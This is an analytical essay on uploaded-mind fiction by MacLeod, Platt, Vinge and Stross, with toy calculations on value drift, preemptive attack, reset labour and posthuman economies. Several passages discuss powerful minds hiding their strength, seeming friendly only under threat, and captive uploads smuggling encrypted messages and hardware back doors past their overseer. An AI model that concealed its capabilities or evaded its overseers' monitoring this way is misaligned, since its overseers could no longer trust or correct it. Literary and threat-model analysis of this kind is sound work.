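Another character, Mary-Lou Smith, uses the same philosophy against Ellen. *The free development of each is the condition of the war of all against all* (Shalizi, 2015) quotes their argument. Mary-Lou asks why greater power should make the Jovians worse than humans, when it might make them better. She accepts that good means good for us, but asks who "us" is. She argues that humans and posthumans are all minds in a mindless universe, so "us" includes anyone they can work with, and others are enemies only if working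 together is impossible. Shalizi thinks Ellen's case is much the weaker unless she can actually destroy the Jovians, since that would leave no power to join or to fear.

That exception matters because Shalizi's account of cooperation gives Ellen a better reply than the one she gives in the scene. He imagines two bandits. If they work together, each takes $1,000 from a raid. If one betrays the other, the traitor gets $2,000 and the victim loses $500. If both betray each other, they get nothing. If a betrayed bandit never cooperates again, and each raid has a chance d of being followed by another, loyalty earns an average total of $1,000/(1 − d). Betrayal earns $2,000 once, so loyalty earns more if d is greater than one half.

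Suppose one bandit becomes strong enough to rob caravans alone and keep $2,000 every time. He no longer needs his partner, so he gains by betraying him however many raids are still to come. Mary-Lou's alliance would have a similar problem once the Jovians neither needed nor feared humans. This gives humans a reason to strike while they can and the Jovians a reason to hide their strength, and each side's suspicion would make the other's more reasonable.

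Ellen considers whether posthumans might value humans the way adults value babies. In a passage that Shalizi quotes, she observes that human babies have power over adults, without being able to hurt them, because adults value them. But she explains that natural selection built this feeling into human nervous systems, and that people could probably remove it if they wanted to. A posthuman who can rewrite its own mind could likewise remove whatever made it care about humans.

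### Why a human origin is no guarantee

MacLeod's history suggests that the Outwarders' human origins are a poor reason to trust their descendants to keep some sympathy for people after two hundred years of fast thinking. In a simplified model of the problem, with invented numbers, a friendly mind has a 1% chance of becoming hostile in each subjective century, and a hostile mind has the same chance of becoming friendly. A mind that started out friendly is friendly after n centuries with probability ½ + ½(0.98)^n.

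| Outside time | Speed | Subjective time | Chance of being friendly, if friendly at first | Chance of being friendly, if hostile at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | Human | 200 years | 98% | 2% |
| 1 year | 1,000 times faster | 1,000 years | 91% | 9% |
| 10 years | 1,000 times faster | 10,000 years | 57% | 43% |
| 200 years | 1,000 times faster | 200,000 years | 50% | 50% |

It would make sense to judge these minds by what they were like two centuries ago if they ran at human speed, but they run a thousand times faster, so their original character is almost no guide to what they are like now. Analysts discuss such changes more generally as value drift. A mind could try to prevent them, as Inoshiro does in *Diaspora* by sealing in one set of beliefs, but outsiders would need some way to check that it had done so.

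The same table weakens part of the case against the Jovians. Sullivan told the extropians' list in October 2000 that the Jovians were a threat because they came from selfish and aggressive people who had bragged about the coming extinction of humanity. But if a friendly origin is no longer reassuring after 200,000 subjective years, a hostile origin should no longer count against them either. Sullivan's stronger reason for distrust was that Ellen could never tell whether peaceful Jovians were honest or planning to turn on her. Their good behaviour while the Division has its weapons trained on Jupiter is weak evidence of how they would behave without that threat, much as the jewel's good behaviour under its teacher was in "Learning to Be Me".

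MacLeod also doesn't treat every fast mind as dangerous. Sullivan pointed out that the first fast minds in the series, in *The Star Fraction*, were innocent and that humans wiped them out. Sullivan also noted that another, which was friendly to humans, had secretly created the Solar Union. Broderick remembered the hostile uploads as "a kind of botched first pass". So the series supports Ellen's fear less well than it supports a narrower one, that nobody can predict how such minds will turn out.

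### What the ending settles

The Division eventually talks to the creatures on Jupiter, and they seem reasonable. At its request, they stop the viruses and explain how to use the wormhole. Meanwhile, Ellen is temporarily uploaded and realises she was wrong to think uploads have no inner life.

Readers know that Ellen is conscious as an upload because they can read her thoughts. Anyone else in the Union would have only her word for it. Even Ellen might not be sure once she was back in her body, because a machine could have written her memory of the upload without experiencing anything. MacLeod, who didn't believe that computers could be conscious, makes his uploads conscious as a premise of the story and doesn't argue that real ones would be.

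Then several groups on New Mars ignore the Union's warnings and send ships through the wormhole to trade with Jupiter. Something from Jupiter takes over the ships. The Division responds by bombarding Jupiter with comets to kill every mind on it.

By now Ellen can't justify the attack by saying that the Jovians feel nothing. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999) gives the Union's population as thirty billion. If the chance that the Jovians would kill everyone was p, leaving them alone would lead to 30p billion human deaths on average. If there were three billion Jovians and each counted as much as a human, attacking would save more lives than it took only if p was above 10%. With more than thirty billion Jovians, no risk would be high enough to justify attacking. If they weren't conscious, almost any risk would be. Ellen doesn't need this calculation because under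 the true knowledge only human lives count, but a reader who rejects that rule needs some idea of p.

MacLeod leaves p very uncertain. Hanson thought viruses had taken over the ships, while Sullivan thought an actual Jovian had done it. Even if Sullivan is right, one hostile Jovian wouldn't prove that the others had agreed to the attack or known about it. In *Which Singularity Don't You Want?* (2005), Sullivan added that the Jovians who died were the "newly sane descendants" of those who had built the wormhole and gone mad. The Division could have destroyed the captured ships and kept guarding Jupiter, as it had for two centuries, but every year of waiting would have given the faster Jovian minds more time to find a way out.

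The human victory is easier to doubt than the danger. Another subscriber, Andrew Lias, complained that MacLeod had made the posthumans inept to serve the plot, and Hanson agreed. When Pete Tillman asked a newsgroup why such powerful minds would leave themselves open to so crude an attack, Sullivan guessed that they might have been short of metals or energy. He also wondered whether all of them had died, since any survivors of a comet attack would be wise not to announce themselves. Allbery defends the premise more persuasively, arguing that a posthuman civilisation need not be united or stable and that humans could exploit its sudden collapses. But humans could not count on such a collapse in advance.

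The attack also protects New Mars. In a comment on MacLeod's *Response*, a reader recalls Reid saying near the end that the Union would have done better to let the Jovians rampage through the wormhole, and joking, "What are socialists for?" Shalizi's review leaves open whether Ellen is the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

### The Rapture for nerds

In *The Cassini Division*, a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to SF Encyclopedia. Some evangelical Christians expect a Rapture in which Jesus will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The joke is that people who consider themselves rational have recreated this hope, with uploading in place of salvation and themselves as the chosen.

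The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with using the phrase first. His friend Stross said in a 2012 online discussion that MacLeod had picked it up somewhere else, but couldn't remember where (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb (2012), in *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*). The extropians made much the same joke about themselves. The technology magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that they called the coming upheaval "the technorapture".

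The comparison may explain why the Singularity appeals to some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to expect it. Sullivan objected to readers who quoted the line as if it did, because in the novel the nerds "turned out to be *right*". They got their Rapture and were conscious afterwards, although they also went mad.

Hanson read the novel in October 2000, two years after it came out. He told the other extropians on the list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" and that the book portrayed selfishness as their great crime. He thought outsiders really did see extropians as selfish and unsophisticated, and that this might explain why so few people liked cryonics.

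Broderick replied that MacLeod gives his characters knee-jerk reactions and often revises them later, so his work takes no consistent position. Hanson answered that a novel can have a point of view whatever its author thinks, and that this one is against uploads who give up human form, speed and styles of thought. Lias mentioned that some characters call the destruction of the posthumans genocide. He also reported that MacLeod said the book's only intentional moral was that posthumans should finish upgrading before they turn aggressive. J. R. Molloy rejected welcoming the fast minds as humanity's successors, arguing that minds able to talk humans into that would be even more dangerous.

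The novel's warning did not worry Hanson, because he thought people like the extropians would never have that much power. He argued that large social forces cause most change, and that coalitions of many kinds of people control any organisation big enough to dominate others. That may be true of ordinary nerds, but the Outwarders didn't need a coalition, because they could make millions of workers out of the people they had captured.

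## Platt's The Silicon Man and Vinge's "The Cookie Monster": minds owned by whoever runs the computer

The Outwarders in MacLeod's novels kill their opponents and put the uploads to work as slaves, but MacLeod is mostly interested in what the Outwarders become. Charles Platt and Vernor Vinge focus on the captives. In Platt's *The Silicon Man* (1991), a research team murders a man who has found out too much and holds his uploaded mind captive. In Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" (2003), the captives are office staff who don't know they are captives and have to work it out again each time their owner restarts them.

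### The first test subject

Platt's novel takes place in Long Beach, California, in 2030. Publishers Weekly's *The Silicon Man & Protektor* (2015) describes LifeScan as a government-funded project to create artificial intelligence for the military. Its scientists, led by Rosalind Finch, have secretly given up on designing a mind and are trying to copy human ones, neuron by neuron, so that they can live forever. Leo Gottbaum, a supposedly retired scientist who wrote some of the earliest computer viruses and hates all governments, is behind the secret effort.

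James Bayley, who investigates high-technology crime for the FBI, comes across LifeScan while tracing an illegal weapon. According to the publisher's summary on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Silicon Man*, the LifeScan team stages a fatal car crash and makes him the first person to be uploaded.

Crowcaller's reader review of *The Silicon Man* gives the fullest account of what happens to Bayley. The simulation is realistic, but its water doesn't behave properly and it can't produce convincing people, so Bayley has only other uploads for company. The computer holds seven minds. Gottbaum and the scientists kill themselves to get in, and since nobody had planned a place for Bayley, they keep freezing and restarting him. Once, he wakes to find a scientist desperate for conversation, who tells him that 35 years have passed inside and a few minutes outside. If "a few" means five, she is living about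 3.7 million times faster than a biological human, whereas Egan's richest Copies live seventeen times slower than one.

Bayley's wife, Yumi, doesn't believe his death was an accident and sets out to prove it was murder. She gives up when she comes to think that exposing the project would endanger what is left of her husband. An upload makes an unusually good hostage because his captors don't have to feed him or keep him out of sight. Bayley already has a death certificate, so they could delete him without leaving a body or any evidence that he had still been alive.

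### Infomorphs

Platt invented the word "infomorph" for someone in Bayley's condition, and one of his characters defines it as "intelligence held in a computer memory". The extropians adopted the word, and More (2001) included it in a glossary of the movement's terms, with a page reference to the novel. He had just removed some terms that never caught on, so he evidently thought this one had. The glossary also had a word for Bayley in storage, "inactivate", which More had coined in 1989 for people who are neither living nor permanently dead.

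More's entry for uploading gives the reasons people would do it as easier upgrades and self-modification, and a backup in case of accident. Bayley's captors have given him none of these benefits. The cultural critic Mark Dery, who admitted to daydreaming about life as an infomorph, wrote that he was still haunted by Bayley's discovery that he is a cloud of electrons and will never hold his wife and child again.

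An infomorph can do little about its situation. One of Platt's characters explains that infomorphs can't alter the hardware they run on, any more than a recording can alter its own tape. The media theorist Paul Levinson quoted this comparison in a 1993 review, and later referred readers to the review in a post about a television drama (Levinson (2019), in *Years and Years 1.6 (Finale)*).

Levinson thought the comparison was slightly wrong, because a loud enough recording might blow the speaker, which might eventually damage the tape. But he agreed that even uploads with complete control of their simulated world would need somebody outside to repair the machine.

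### Gottbaum's self-restraint

Gottbaum solves this problem by no longer depending on any one machine. He finds a way to simulate LifeScan's special hardware on ordinary computers, then sends copies of himself across the networks to infect as many computers as possible. The copies shut down every government computer and leave the rest alone. Gottbaum explains this to Bayley and puts him back into storage. Bayley wakes twenty years later, and Yumi greets him. Governments are gone, virtual worlds are large and cheap, and living people visit their dead relatives there.

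Burns (1991), reviewing *The Silicon Man* for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, nominated the novel for the society's annual award. He liked its politics but thought the turn against authority came much too suddenly. He also warned that even sympathetic readers would have trouble with "an instance of absolute power failing to corrupt". crowcaller, who disliked the politics, found the ending just as abrupt.

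Burns avoided giving away the plot, but he presumably meant Gottbaum, whose project has already murdered a man for getting in its way. Nobody can vote Gottbaum out or track down all of his copies. The ending works only if he and every copy want nothing more for twenty years after the governments fall. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of deciding to use its power for itself. The chance that none of them does so in twenty years is 0.9999^20,000, or about 14%. Burns called the flaw "far from fatal", which is fair for a thriller. But Bayley goes free only because the people who could have kept him in storage decide to let him out.

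### A good first job

The captors in *The Silicon Man* want Bayley out of the way and don't need his work. The owner in "The Cookie Monster" has a much bigger computer and uses uploads as staff. The story appeared in the magazine *Analog* in October 2003 and won a Hugo Award for best novella, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*.

Dixie Mae Leigh, whose best job until now was flipping burgers, has just finished six days of customer support training at LotsaTech, a huge technology company. She has a desk by a window in the hills above Los Angeles, and she intends to make a career of the job. Her team follows two rules that sound like ordinary office policy. Their instructor has told them to finish anything they start on the same day, and they sign their replies with house names (hers is AnnetteG) so that customers won't notice when a different person answers.

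On her first day of real work, a lewd message arrives through the help address. The sender knows about a tree house that she burned down when she was nine, a secret that she shares only with her father. He also hints at the number of another building, 0999. She storms off to find him, and a colleague named Victor tags along. They gradually work out where they are:

1. In Building 0999 they meet graduate students who are marking an exam for a UCLA professor, Gerry Reich. Dixie Mae thinks it is 22 June, but the students think it is the 15th. Her watch, which takes its time from whichever building she is in, now agrees with them.
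2. One of the students, Ellen Garcia, suspects that Reich has drugged the support team and given them false memories of a week's training.
3. In Building 0925, where a team is analysing internet traffic for the National Security Agency, it is 10 August. One of the analysts is also Ellen Garcia. The two Ellens have the same memories up to a test that Reich gave them in a campus gym, and different ones since. Drugs can't explain that.
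4. The first Ellen has made three phone calls that day. Two went to voicemail, and the third reached a friend who had taken the same test, so she has no evidence of having spoken to anyone outside.
5. Dixie Mae and one of the analysts both remember that the toilets at the gym were as clean as a hospital. The next thing they remember is a bus to LotsaTech.
6. Years earlier, Reich had published a theory of uploading. People laughed at it because it needed far more computing power than anyone had.

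The Ellens, who read a lot of science fiction, list stories with similar plots, along with Moravec's essay "Pigs in Cyberspace". Dixie Mae suggests comparing the three teams they know about. When Victor proposes that a superadvanced intelligence is toying with them, she replies that customer support and surveillance are worth money in the world she comes from, so the owner is probably somebody from that world who wants cheap labour. They later find a fourth team that completes the pattern.

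| Team | What they believe | Length of run | Contact with outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam markers | A one-day job at $100 a question | One day | Phone calls that seem to work |
| Customer support | The start of a career | One week | Customers' questions, but no phones |
| Traffic analysts | A summer job | Three months | None |
| Two hardware researchers | A last chance at a doctorate | One year | Monthly messages to Reich |

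At the end of each run, Reich resets the team and starts it on new work. One of the Ellens notices that the longer runs are more strictly isolated, because people with more time are more likely to catch a contradiction. The contradictions can be large. While admiring how real everything looks, Dixie Mae sees the Empire State Building in the middle of downtown Los Angeles and thinks nothing of it. Ellen explains that people notice a contradiction only when they think about both halves of it at once.

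### What a fresh first day is worth

Earlier that day, Victor tells Dixie Mae that LotsaTech has hired the wrong people, because they are bright and keen but none of them will last the summer. They are ideal for Reich's purposes because he only ever needs their first day.

An example with invented numbers shows what Reich gains. Suppose he has 10 million questions to answer. A living support worker costs $120 a day, trains for six days, then answers an average of 30 questions a day for 60 days before she gets bored and quits. As an upload fresh from training, she answers 40 on her first day. Scanning and training her is a one-time cost of $1 million, and each day of her work takes $10 of computing. If Reich left her running, she would get bored too and average 30 a day.

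| Workforce | Days of work | Cost per day | Scanning and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living staff | 333,333 | $120 | $4.0 million | $44.0 million |
| Unpaid uploads, never reset | 333,333 | $10 | $1.0 million | $4.3 million |
| Unpaid uploads, reset daily | 250,000 | $10 | $1.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Uploads reset daily but paid $120 | 250,000 | $130 | $1.0 million | $33.5 million |

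Reich saves nearly $40 million by copying one worker and not paying her. Resetting her saves only about $800,000 more. If he had to pay each copy what he pays a living person, most of the advantage would disappear. Hanson's essays discuss what copies would earn if they could compete for jobs. If all the questions were available at the start, a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed could answer them in 250 eight-hour shifts of their own time, or two hours of Reich's.

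Resetting also throws away experience. Dixie Mae expects to get really good at her job. If she would be at her best after five weeks, Reich ought to save her at that point and always restart her from that file. But then she would have five weeks of memories in which to find something odd.

Resets are more useful for keeping her ignorant. Suppose she has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of working out what has happened to her. Over 250,000 separate days, about 250 copies would work it out, but the reset would erase the discovery before the next morning. A copy that was never reset would have about a 31% chance of working it out within a year, and it would remember what it had learned.

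### Paying in promises

Dixie Mae can't ask for better terms because she doesn't know what she is worth. She thinks she is a trainee who has answered 22 questions. If she went on strike, Reich would see her team's output fall and restart the team. In Shalizi's example of the two bandits, a traitor profits only once because his victim remembers and never cooperates again. Reich's victims forget, so he could collect the traitor's $2,000 on every raid and would never earn more by keeping his word.

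Resets also let an owner rehearse. Suppose Reich wanted her to agree to something and she had a 5% chance of accepting each version of the offer. If he tried a hundred versions and reset her after every refusal, he would have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one yes. The copy who agreed would not know that earlier copies had refused.

Complaining is just as hard. Her answers to customers leave the simulation, but Reich can read anything she writes. If Reich let the living Dixie Mae go home after the scan, she has no reason to suspect that she has a copy, and nobody else would report the copy missing. A court would also have to accept that a program can be wronged, and Stross opens *Accelerando* with that question.

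The uploads have some privacy. Ellen thinks that their thoughts are too scattered and individual for anyone outside to interpret, and that they probably run too fast for Reich to follow. But he can watch their output, read their text or send in a spy. The spy is Victor, whom they catch typing a warning into his notepad. Victor isn't worried about being reset, because Reich has promised to merge him back into his living body, and he has seen a demonstration. The Ellens laugh at him. They reckon that the difficulty of loading memories into an existing brain grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the demonstration must have been staged. They ask why Reich never sends a copy of himself. Victor escapes by triggering a hidden control in his trouser zip, which probably just deletes him.

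Reich can therefore promise a spy a way home, a grader $100 a question and a trainee a career, because he resets or deletes them before he has to deliver.

The duplicates in David Brin's *Kiln People* (2002), which the Ellens also mention, are treated slightly better. These clay bodies, called dittos, each last a day. The detective Albert Morris sends them into danger and afterwards "inloads" their memories, even from dittos that have been shot or drowned. A ditto knows what it is from the start, and it works for its own original, whose interests it mostly shares. Its only reward is inloading, which makes its day part of a life that continues, but the original can refuse to inload it. The blog *A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude* (2003) points out that a ditto has to do something interesting enough to be worth remembering, and found the dittos' cheerfulness about this "almost implausibly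 breezy". Makers can also adjust a ditto's personality for its job, so the cheerfulness may be built in. Even so, Kirkus Reviews' review of *Kiln People* mentions a cheap green ditto, made by Morris for errands, that goes off on its own. A ditto that doesn't expect to be inloaded has no selfish reason to do the housework, and Brin's originals, unlike Reich, have to deal with workers who know that.

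### Messages across a reset

Dixie Mae and the Ellens follow the clues in the email to a vault door near the top of the hill. Behind it are Rob Lusk, who is Reich's best graduate student, and Danny Eastland, a chemist. Dixie Mae remembers reading in *Newsweek* that Danny was dead. Both men think it is September 2011 and they are starting a one-year project. Rob must improve a quantum computer that a team in Georgia has supposedly built, or the university will throw him out without a doctorate. Rob designed the computer himself, in years he has forgotten, and he is running on it.

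Reich can wipe the support team clean because tomorrow's answers don't depend on today's. Research is different. If Rob had to start from nothing every year he would make the same discoveries every year, so Reich has to give him his old results, disguised as someone else's. This lets some information through the reset, and Rob and Danny have learned to add to it. They call their hidden file a cookie, after the small files that websites leave on a visitor's computer so that they can recognise the same visitor next time. The method has several steps:

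1. During each run, Rob and Danny write down what they have learned, encrypt it and hide it in a file of raw data that Reich will pass on to the next Rob.
2. They put the key in the header of an insulting email, which they leave in unused storage in the company's mail system. Reich would be more likely to find it among Rob's own files.
3. In the next run, the email reaches Dixie Mae and makes her furious. Each clue in it needs a different person to solve it, and for the last one she taps on the vault door in a code that she made up as a child.
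4. She arrives on Rob's first day. He types in the key, and the file opens with a welcome to the 1,237th run of his life.
5. Rob and Danny then have a year to improve the plan. Dixie Mae tells them which insults will work on her next time and goes back to her desk, so that nobody will notice she was away.

The first message got through by luck. As far as Rob and Danny can reconstruct it, they were drunk at the end of another failed year and sent something obscene to the help address, and Dixie Mae came looking for whoever wrote it. In most of her runs she still never finds out, and she reaches them only once in each of their years.

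The story's weak point is that Reich has to keep missing the file, which covers more than a thousand years. If he had a 1% chance of discovering it in each run, the chance of his missing it a thousand times in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. For the prisoners to have even a 50% chance of escaping detection, the risk would have to be below 0.07% per run. Vinge makes this a little easier to believe by having Reich rely on Rob and Danny to design his hardware, which has let them fill it with secret back doors. Rob has spent centuries redesigning the machine he runs on, which Platt's infomorphs had no way to do.

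Dixie Mae has about half an hour left when the Ellens read Reich's goals for the coming year. One goal is a technique that would let him alter uploaded minds directly. He could then remove the mismatched dates, and perhaps make the workers unable to recognise clues. Rob and Danny can't refuse to develop it, because Reich will get suspicious unless they make believable progress. Dixie Mae walks back to Customer Support, where she will forget all of this, and leaves them with a year to think of a solution.

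## Stross's Accelerando stories: from the rights of uploaded lobsters to the end of the human economy

The first uploads in Charles Stross's *Accelerando* are spiny lobsters. They escape from the laboratory that made them, phone a stranger in Amsterdam and ask for asylum, whereas the captives in Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" can only leave notes for one another.

Their story opens a series of nine about the Macx family: Manfred, his daughter Amber, her son Sirhan and a boy called Manni. The series runs from the near future to a time when computers have replaced most of the planets. Stross (2005), in *Accelerando*, lists the issues of *Asimov's SF Magazine* in which the stories first appeared:

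| Story | Issue | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Lobsters" | June 2001 | Manfred finds work for the escaped uploads |
| "Troubadour" | October/November 2001 | Thousands of lawsuits hit his self-running companies |
| "Tourist" | February 2002 | He loses his computerised glasses, and much of his mind with them |
| "Halo" | June 2002 | Amber escapes from her mother to Jupiter |
| "Router" | September 2002 | An uploaded Amber sets out for an alien network |
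| "Nightfall" | April 2003 | She and her crew are stranded there |
| "Curator" | December 2003 | The crew come home to an economy that has no use for humans |
| "Elector" | October/November 2004 | Refugees at Saturn vote on whether to flee |
| "Survivor" | December 2004 | Manni grows up far from the Sun |

The novel followed on 5 July 2005. Stross's own recollection of the dates varies, and he has said online that "Lobsters" came out in 2002. He thanks MacLeod and Broderick for reading drafts, so the novel came out of the same small circle as some of the other books.

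### The lobsters' request

Manfred invents things and gives them away, and grateful people provide his hotels and flights. A caller with a Russian accent tells him that it works for the KGB and wants to defect. He takes it for an old spy program. He says that if it wants to survive, it could post its state vector, the file that records its whole mind, on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete it. The caller is horrified at the thought of losing its autonomy and protests, "Am not open source!" Manfred throws the phone into a canal.

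The caller has a point. Moravec thought of a spare copy as insurance, but anyone who holds the copy can also run it. If a thousand strangers had the file and each had a 1% chance of abusing it in a given year, at least one of them almost certainly would that year.

The caller tries again the next day and explains itself more clearly. The company Bezier-Soros had uploaded the lobsters by gradual replacement. The uploads woke up, absorbed a program that lets them use language, and broke into the website of the Moscow Windows NT User Group. They want to get away from people before the Singularity.

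Stross portrays the uploaded lobsters as a "dim-witted collective" that is baffled by advertisements and doesn't quite understand dry land. Manfred pities them because he expects to become like them one day, an upload lost in a world built by and for much cleverer minds.

He also knows somebody who needs a crew. The entrepreneur Bob Franklin wants to build a self-replicating factory on a comet. The comet will be too far away to control from Earth, a human crew would cost too much for a fifty-year trip, and nobody can write an AI good enough to do the job. Manfred proposes the lobsters. As insurance for them, he asks Franklin to beam a copy of them towards alien computers that astronomers think they have spotted in the Andromeda galaxy. (By the story's own figures, the copy would arrive in 2.9 million years.)

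### "But they're only uploads"

Manfred makes his case for the lobsters to Franklin and Pamela in a bar. Pamela, Manfred's former fiancée, works for the US tax authorities. She lets slip that Jim Bezier, the laboratory's owner, has an incurable brain tumour and owes thirty million dollars in tax. Bezier hopes to pay in uploaded cats. The Pentagon would install them in smart bombs and alter what they see so that the target looks like a mouse.

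Manfred asks Pamela how she would like to wake up a thousand times inside a bomb, only to die again. He adds that the kittens may not even be allowed to run. Intelligent, unsocialised cats would be dangerous, so their owners would probably keep them under a permanent death sentence. Pamela replies that uploads are only software. Their owner could restart them on other hardware, such as Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, so she thinks the argument about killing them doesn't apply. She also argues that thirty million dollars would keep a hundred pensioners in nursing homes for life.

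Her reply is better than Manfred admits, but it answers only the charge of killing. By Moravec's standard, destroying a copy right after making it kills nobody, and a kitten restarted from the same file for every bomb would lose only the few minutes of the flight. The kitten would still experience every flight, and erasing its memory of one afterwards wouldn't make that flight less frightening.

Manfred says companies will be uploading humans within a couple of years, so it is a bad time to get used to Pamela's way of thinking. Franklin assumes he will buy the lobsters from Bezier as intellectual property, but Manfred refuses to let him. That morning Manfred patented the use of lobster-derived autopilots in spacecraft and gave the patent to a foundation, so Franklin must either offer the lobsters an employment contract or drop the plan.

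Franklin protests that the lobsters are a network of ten million neurons with a grammar program attached, and he isn't sure they are sentient. Manfred answers that people will say the same about Franklin when his own body fails and he has himself uploaded. He says that if the lobsters "aren't treated as people", later uploads might not be either, though he doesn't insist that lobsters deserve to be treated like humans. He adds that six other companies are working on uploading without considering this.

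This is an appeal to self-interest, and it works on Franklin because he expects to become an upload. It gives Pamela no reason to agree, since she shows no sign of wanting to be one. Manfred also exaggerates when he calls the deal a legal precedent. A private contract binds only the people who sign it, and no court has ruled on the matter, so the other six companies can carry on as before. The lobsters get their deal because Franklin needs a crew and Manfred controls the patent.

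The kittens have neither advantage, and nobody in the bar does anything for them. Someone has been mailing Manfred dead kittens with their brains scooped out. That night Pamela, who wants a child by him and hasn't asked him, ties him to his bed. When he asks why, she says it is "all about property rights". On her way out, she leaves another boxed kitten at his door.

Stross returns to the legal question in "Elector", set some seventy years later. A guide for newcomers to Saturn warns them to register as citizens, or someone could challenge their status as sapient beings. One legal test for sapience is the ability to request citizenship. The lobsters would pass, since they ask for asylum almost as soon as they can speak. A kitten uploaded into a bomb would fail because it can't ask, even though it might suffer just as much.

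### Amber owns herself

Manfred is not an upload, but much of his thinking takes place outside his head. Software agents research whatever interests him and report back. They run on any processor they can borrow, and he reaches them through his glasses. When he loses the glasses in "Tourist", according to the blog Utopia or Dystopia, he loses his identity too. In *Accelerando (2005)*, a Hacker News thread started by eamag (2026), a reader found the episode prophetic and compared Manfred's helplessness to how people's skills waste away when they leave everything to AI agents. Manfred already faces one of an upload's dangers, because he thinks with other people's hardware, which somebody can take away.

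In "Halo", Manfred finds a way for Amber to escape the custody of her mother, Pamela. As Utopia or Dystopia explains, Amber sells herself into slavery to a company in Yemen, whose rights as her owner override Pamela's rights as her mother. The company is on Amber's side, so in practice she owns herself.

Manfred frees his daughter by choosing her owner carefully, whereas he had freed the lobsters by denying that anybody could own them. His daughter's method would suit an upload even better, because an upload starts out as a file that somebody owns. The rich Copies in *Permutation City* have to rely on living trustees, but a Copy would not need one if it belonged to a company that ran itself on instructions the Copy had written. If anyone else got control of the company, however, the law would regard the Copy as the new owner's slave.

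Amber goes to Jupiter with other clever runaways and starts an automatic factory that spreads over the planet's small inner moons. Within a few years she is queen of a state there.

### The crew of the Field Circus

In "Router," Amber sends an upload of herself to a brown dwarf, a dim object too small to be a star, to look for the source of an alien signal. The dwarf is almost three light years away, and even her new kingdom couldn't afford to send a human body that far at nearly the speed of light. The upload's starship, the *Field Circus*, is a one-kilogram computer the size of a Coke can. It holds a few dozen uploaded people running at normal human speed, and lasers near Jupiter push on its sail. The trip takes about seven years.

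Amber's flesh-and-blood original stays at home while her upload travels on the ship. The upload has a crew and a comfortable virtual bar, but she relies on lasers in her original's kingdom. Three years after the ship arrives, the lasers shut down without warning. If she asked why, the reply would take about six years. Durham's Copy in *Permutation City* could at least hold a conversation with the man who controlled his computer.

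The alien signal leads to a router, a junction in a network of wormholes. The civilisations that built up around the network have mostly consumed themselves, and their remnants trade in whatever comes through. (*Utopia or Dystopia* confuses the scavengers at the router, called the Wunch, with Manfred's lobsters.) The aliens can revive humans who arrive as files and use them in trade. Crooked Timber's *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian Fragments* (2009) quotes a remark from the novel that an economy of this kind eats the conscious beings who started it, or "uses them as currency or something".

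Using uploads as money is a new form of ownership. In Platt's novel, Bayley's captors kept him to protect a secret, and in Vinge's story, Gerry Reich wanted Dixie Mae's work. Uploads used as money don't have to do anything, but they must be scarce, because a file that anyone can copy is worthless as money. Their owner would therefore want to hold the only copy of each person and prevent any of them from sending a spare copy to safety.

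When the uploaded Amber gets home, she finds that the original Amber married Sadeq, a Muslim theologian, and had a son, Sirhan. He is the uploaded Amber's child by ancestry, but she has no memory of having him.

### How people drop out of the economy

By then most of the Solar System has stopped doing business with humans. The decline begins with a system that Manfred invented for convenience. In "Troubadour" he has more than sixteen thousand companies. Each has three companies as its directors and is itself a director of three more. Their rules are computer programs, so they can file their own accounts and instruct one another without a human attending meetings. When Pamela's divorce lawyer phones to ask who runs one of the companies, Manfred gives the serial numbers of some others.

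Then somebody automates lawsuits too, and a new one hits Manfred's companies every sixteen seconds, or 5,400 a day. If each took a lawyer an hour to read, he would need 675 lawyers working full time to read them all. One suit accuses a company of using orbital lasers to make a chihuahua bark. Manfred calculates that a week of suits at this rate would clog every court in the United States.

Manfred wants to use the companies to run a planned economy, and he offers them to Gianni Vittoria, an Italian politician who used to teach Marxist economics. Gianni admires the design but warns that if the companies ever direct what people do, Manfred will have enslaved people to an abstract machine. Manfred replies that the market is an abstract machine too. He expects humans to be "obsolete as economic units" within a few decades and hopes to make everyone rich before that happens. Gianni hopes for an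 end to scarcity and thinks uploads should get computing for free, as people get air.

A LessWrong post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, collects the news bulletins that Stross scatters through the later stories. They show how things turn out instead:

1. Companies begin to move too fast for governments. Even in "Lobsters", the fragments of Microsoft create and swap subsidiaries so quickly that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owes the money no longer exists.
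2. Machines take over most of the thinking. By the 2030s there are a thousand trillion processors, each a tenth as powerful as a human brain. Together they outdo the brains of nine billion people by about 11,000 to one.
3. Companies become self-aware. By the 2050s these "corporate carnivores" have pushed humans out of first place, and a group of energy brokers has broken up the planet Mercury.
4. By the 2070s capitalism has collapsed, because a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0 allocates resources better than any market of humans could.
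5. Anyone who wants to take part in Economics 2.0 has to have their mind rebuilt.
6. The posthuman minds that grow out of this economy turn the inner planets into computers. Humans call them the Vile Offspring.

Economics 2.0 is hard to describe, which is part of the joke. Money lets a baker sell bread to strangers knowing only that they can pay. In the passage that Crooked Timber quotes, Economics 2.0 replaces money with calculations based on what all the participants desire and how they experience things. It is as if the price of a loaf depended on how much the buyer, the baker and a million others would enjoy every other possible use of the flour, while all of them constantly rewrote their own tastes. The guide for newcomers to Saturn says that signing a contract with anyone who trades like this is legal but stupid, much like sending your bank details to the son of the Nigerian finance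 minister.

### Why uploading is not enough

Uploads fail in such an economy even though they can think fast and multiply at will. In Hanson's essays, those advantages are enough to take every job from the living. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, cites the passage in which Sirhan explains the failure. Some people uploaded themselves to keep up, and made copies to get more done, but they were still human and couldn't work well outside human limits. People can retrain in an ordinary recession, but Sirhan says that nobody can "retrain as a seagull", and that retooling for Economics 2.0 is just as hard.

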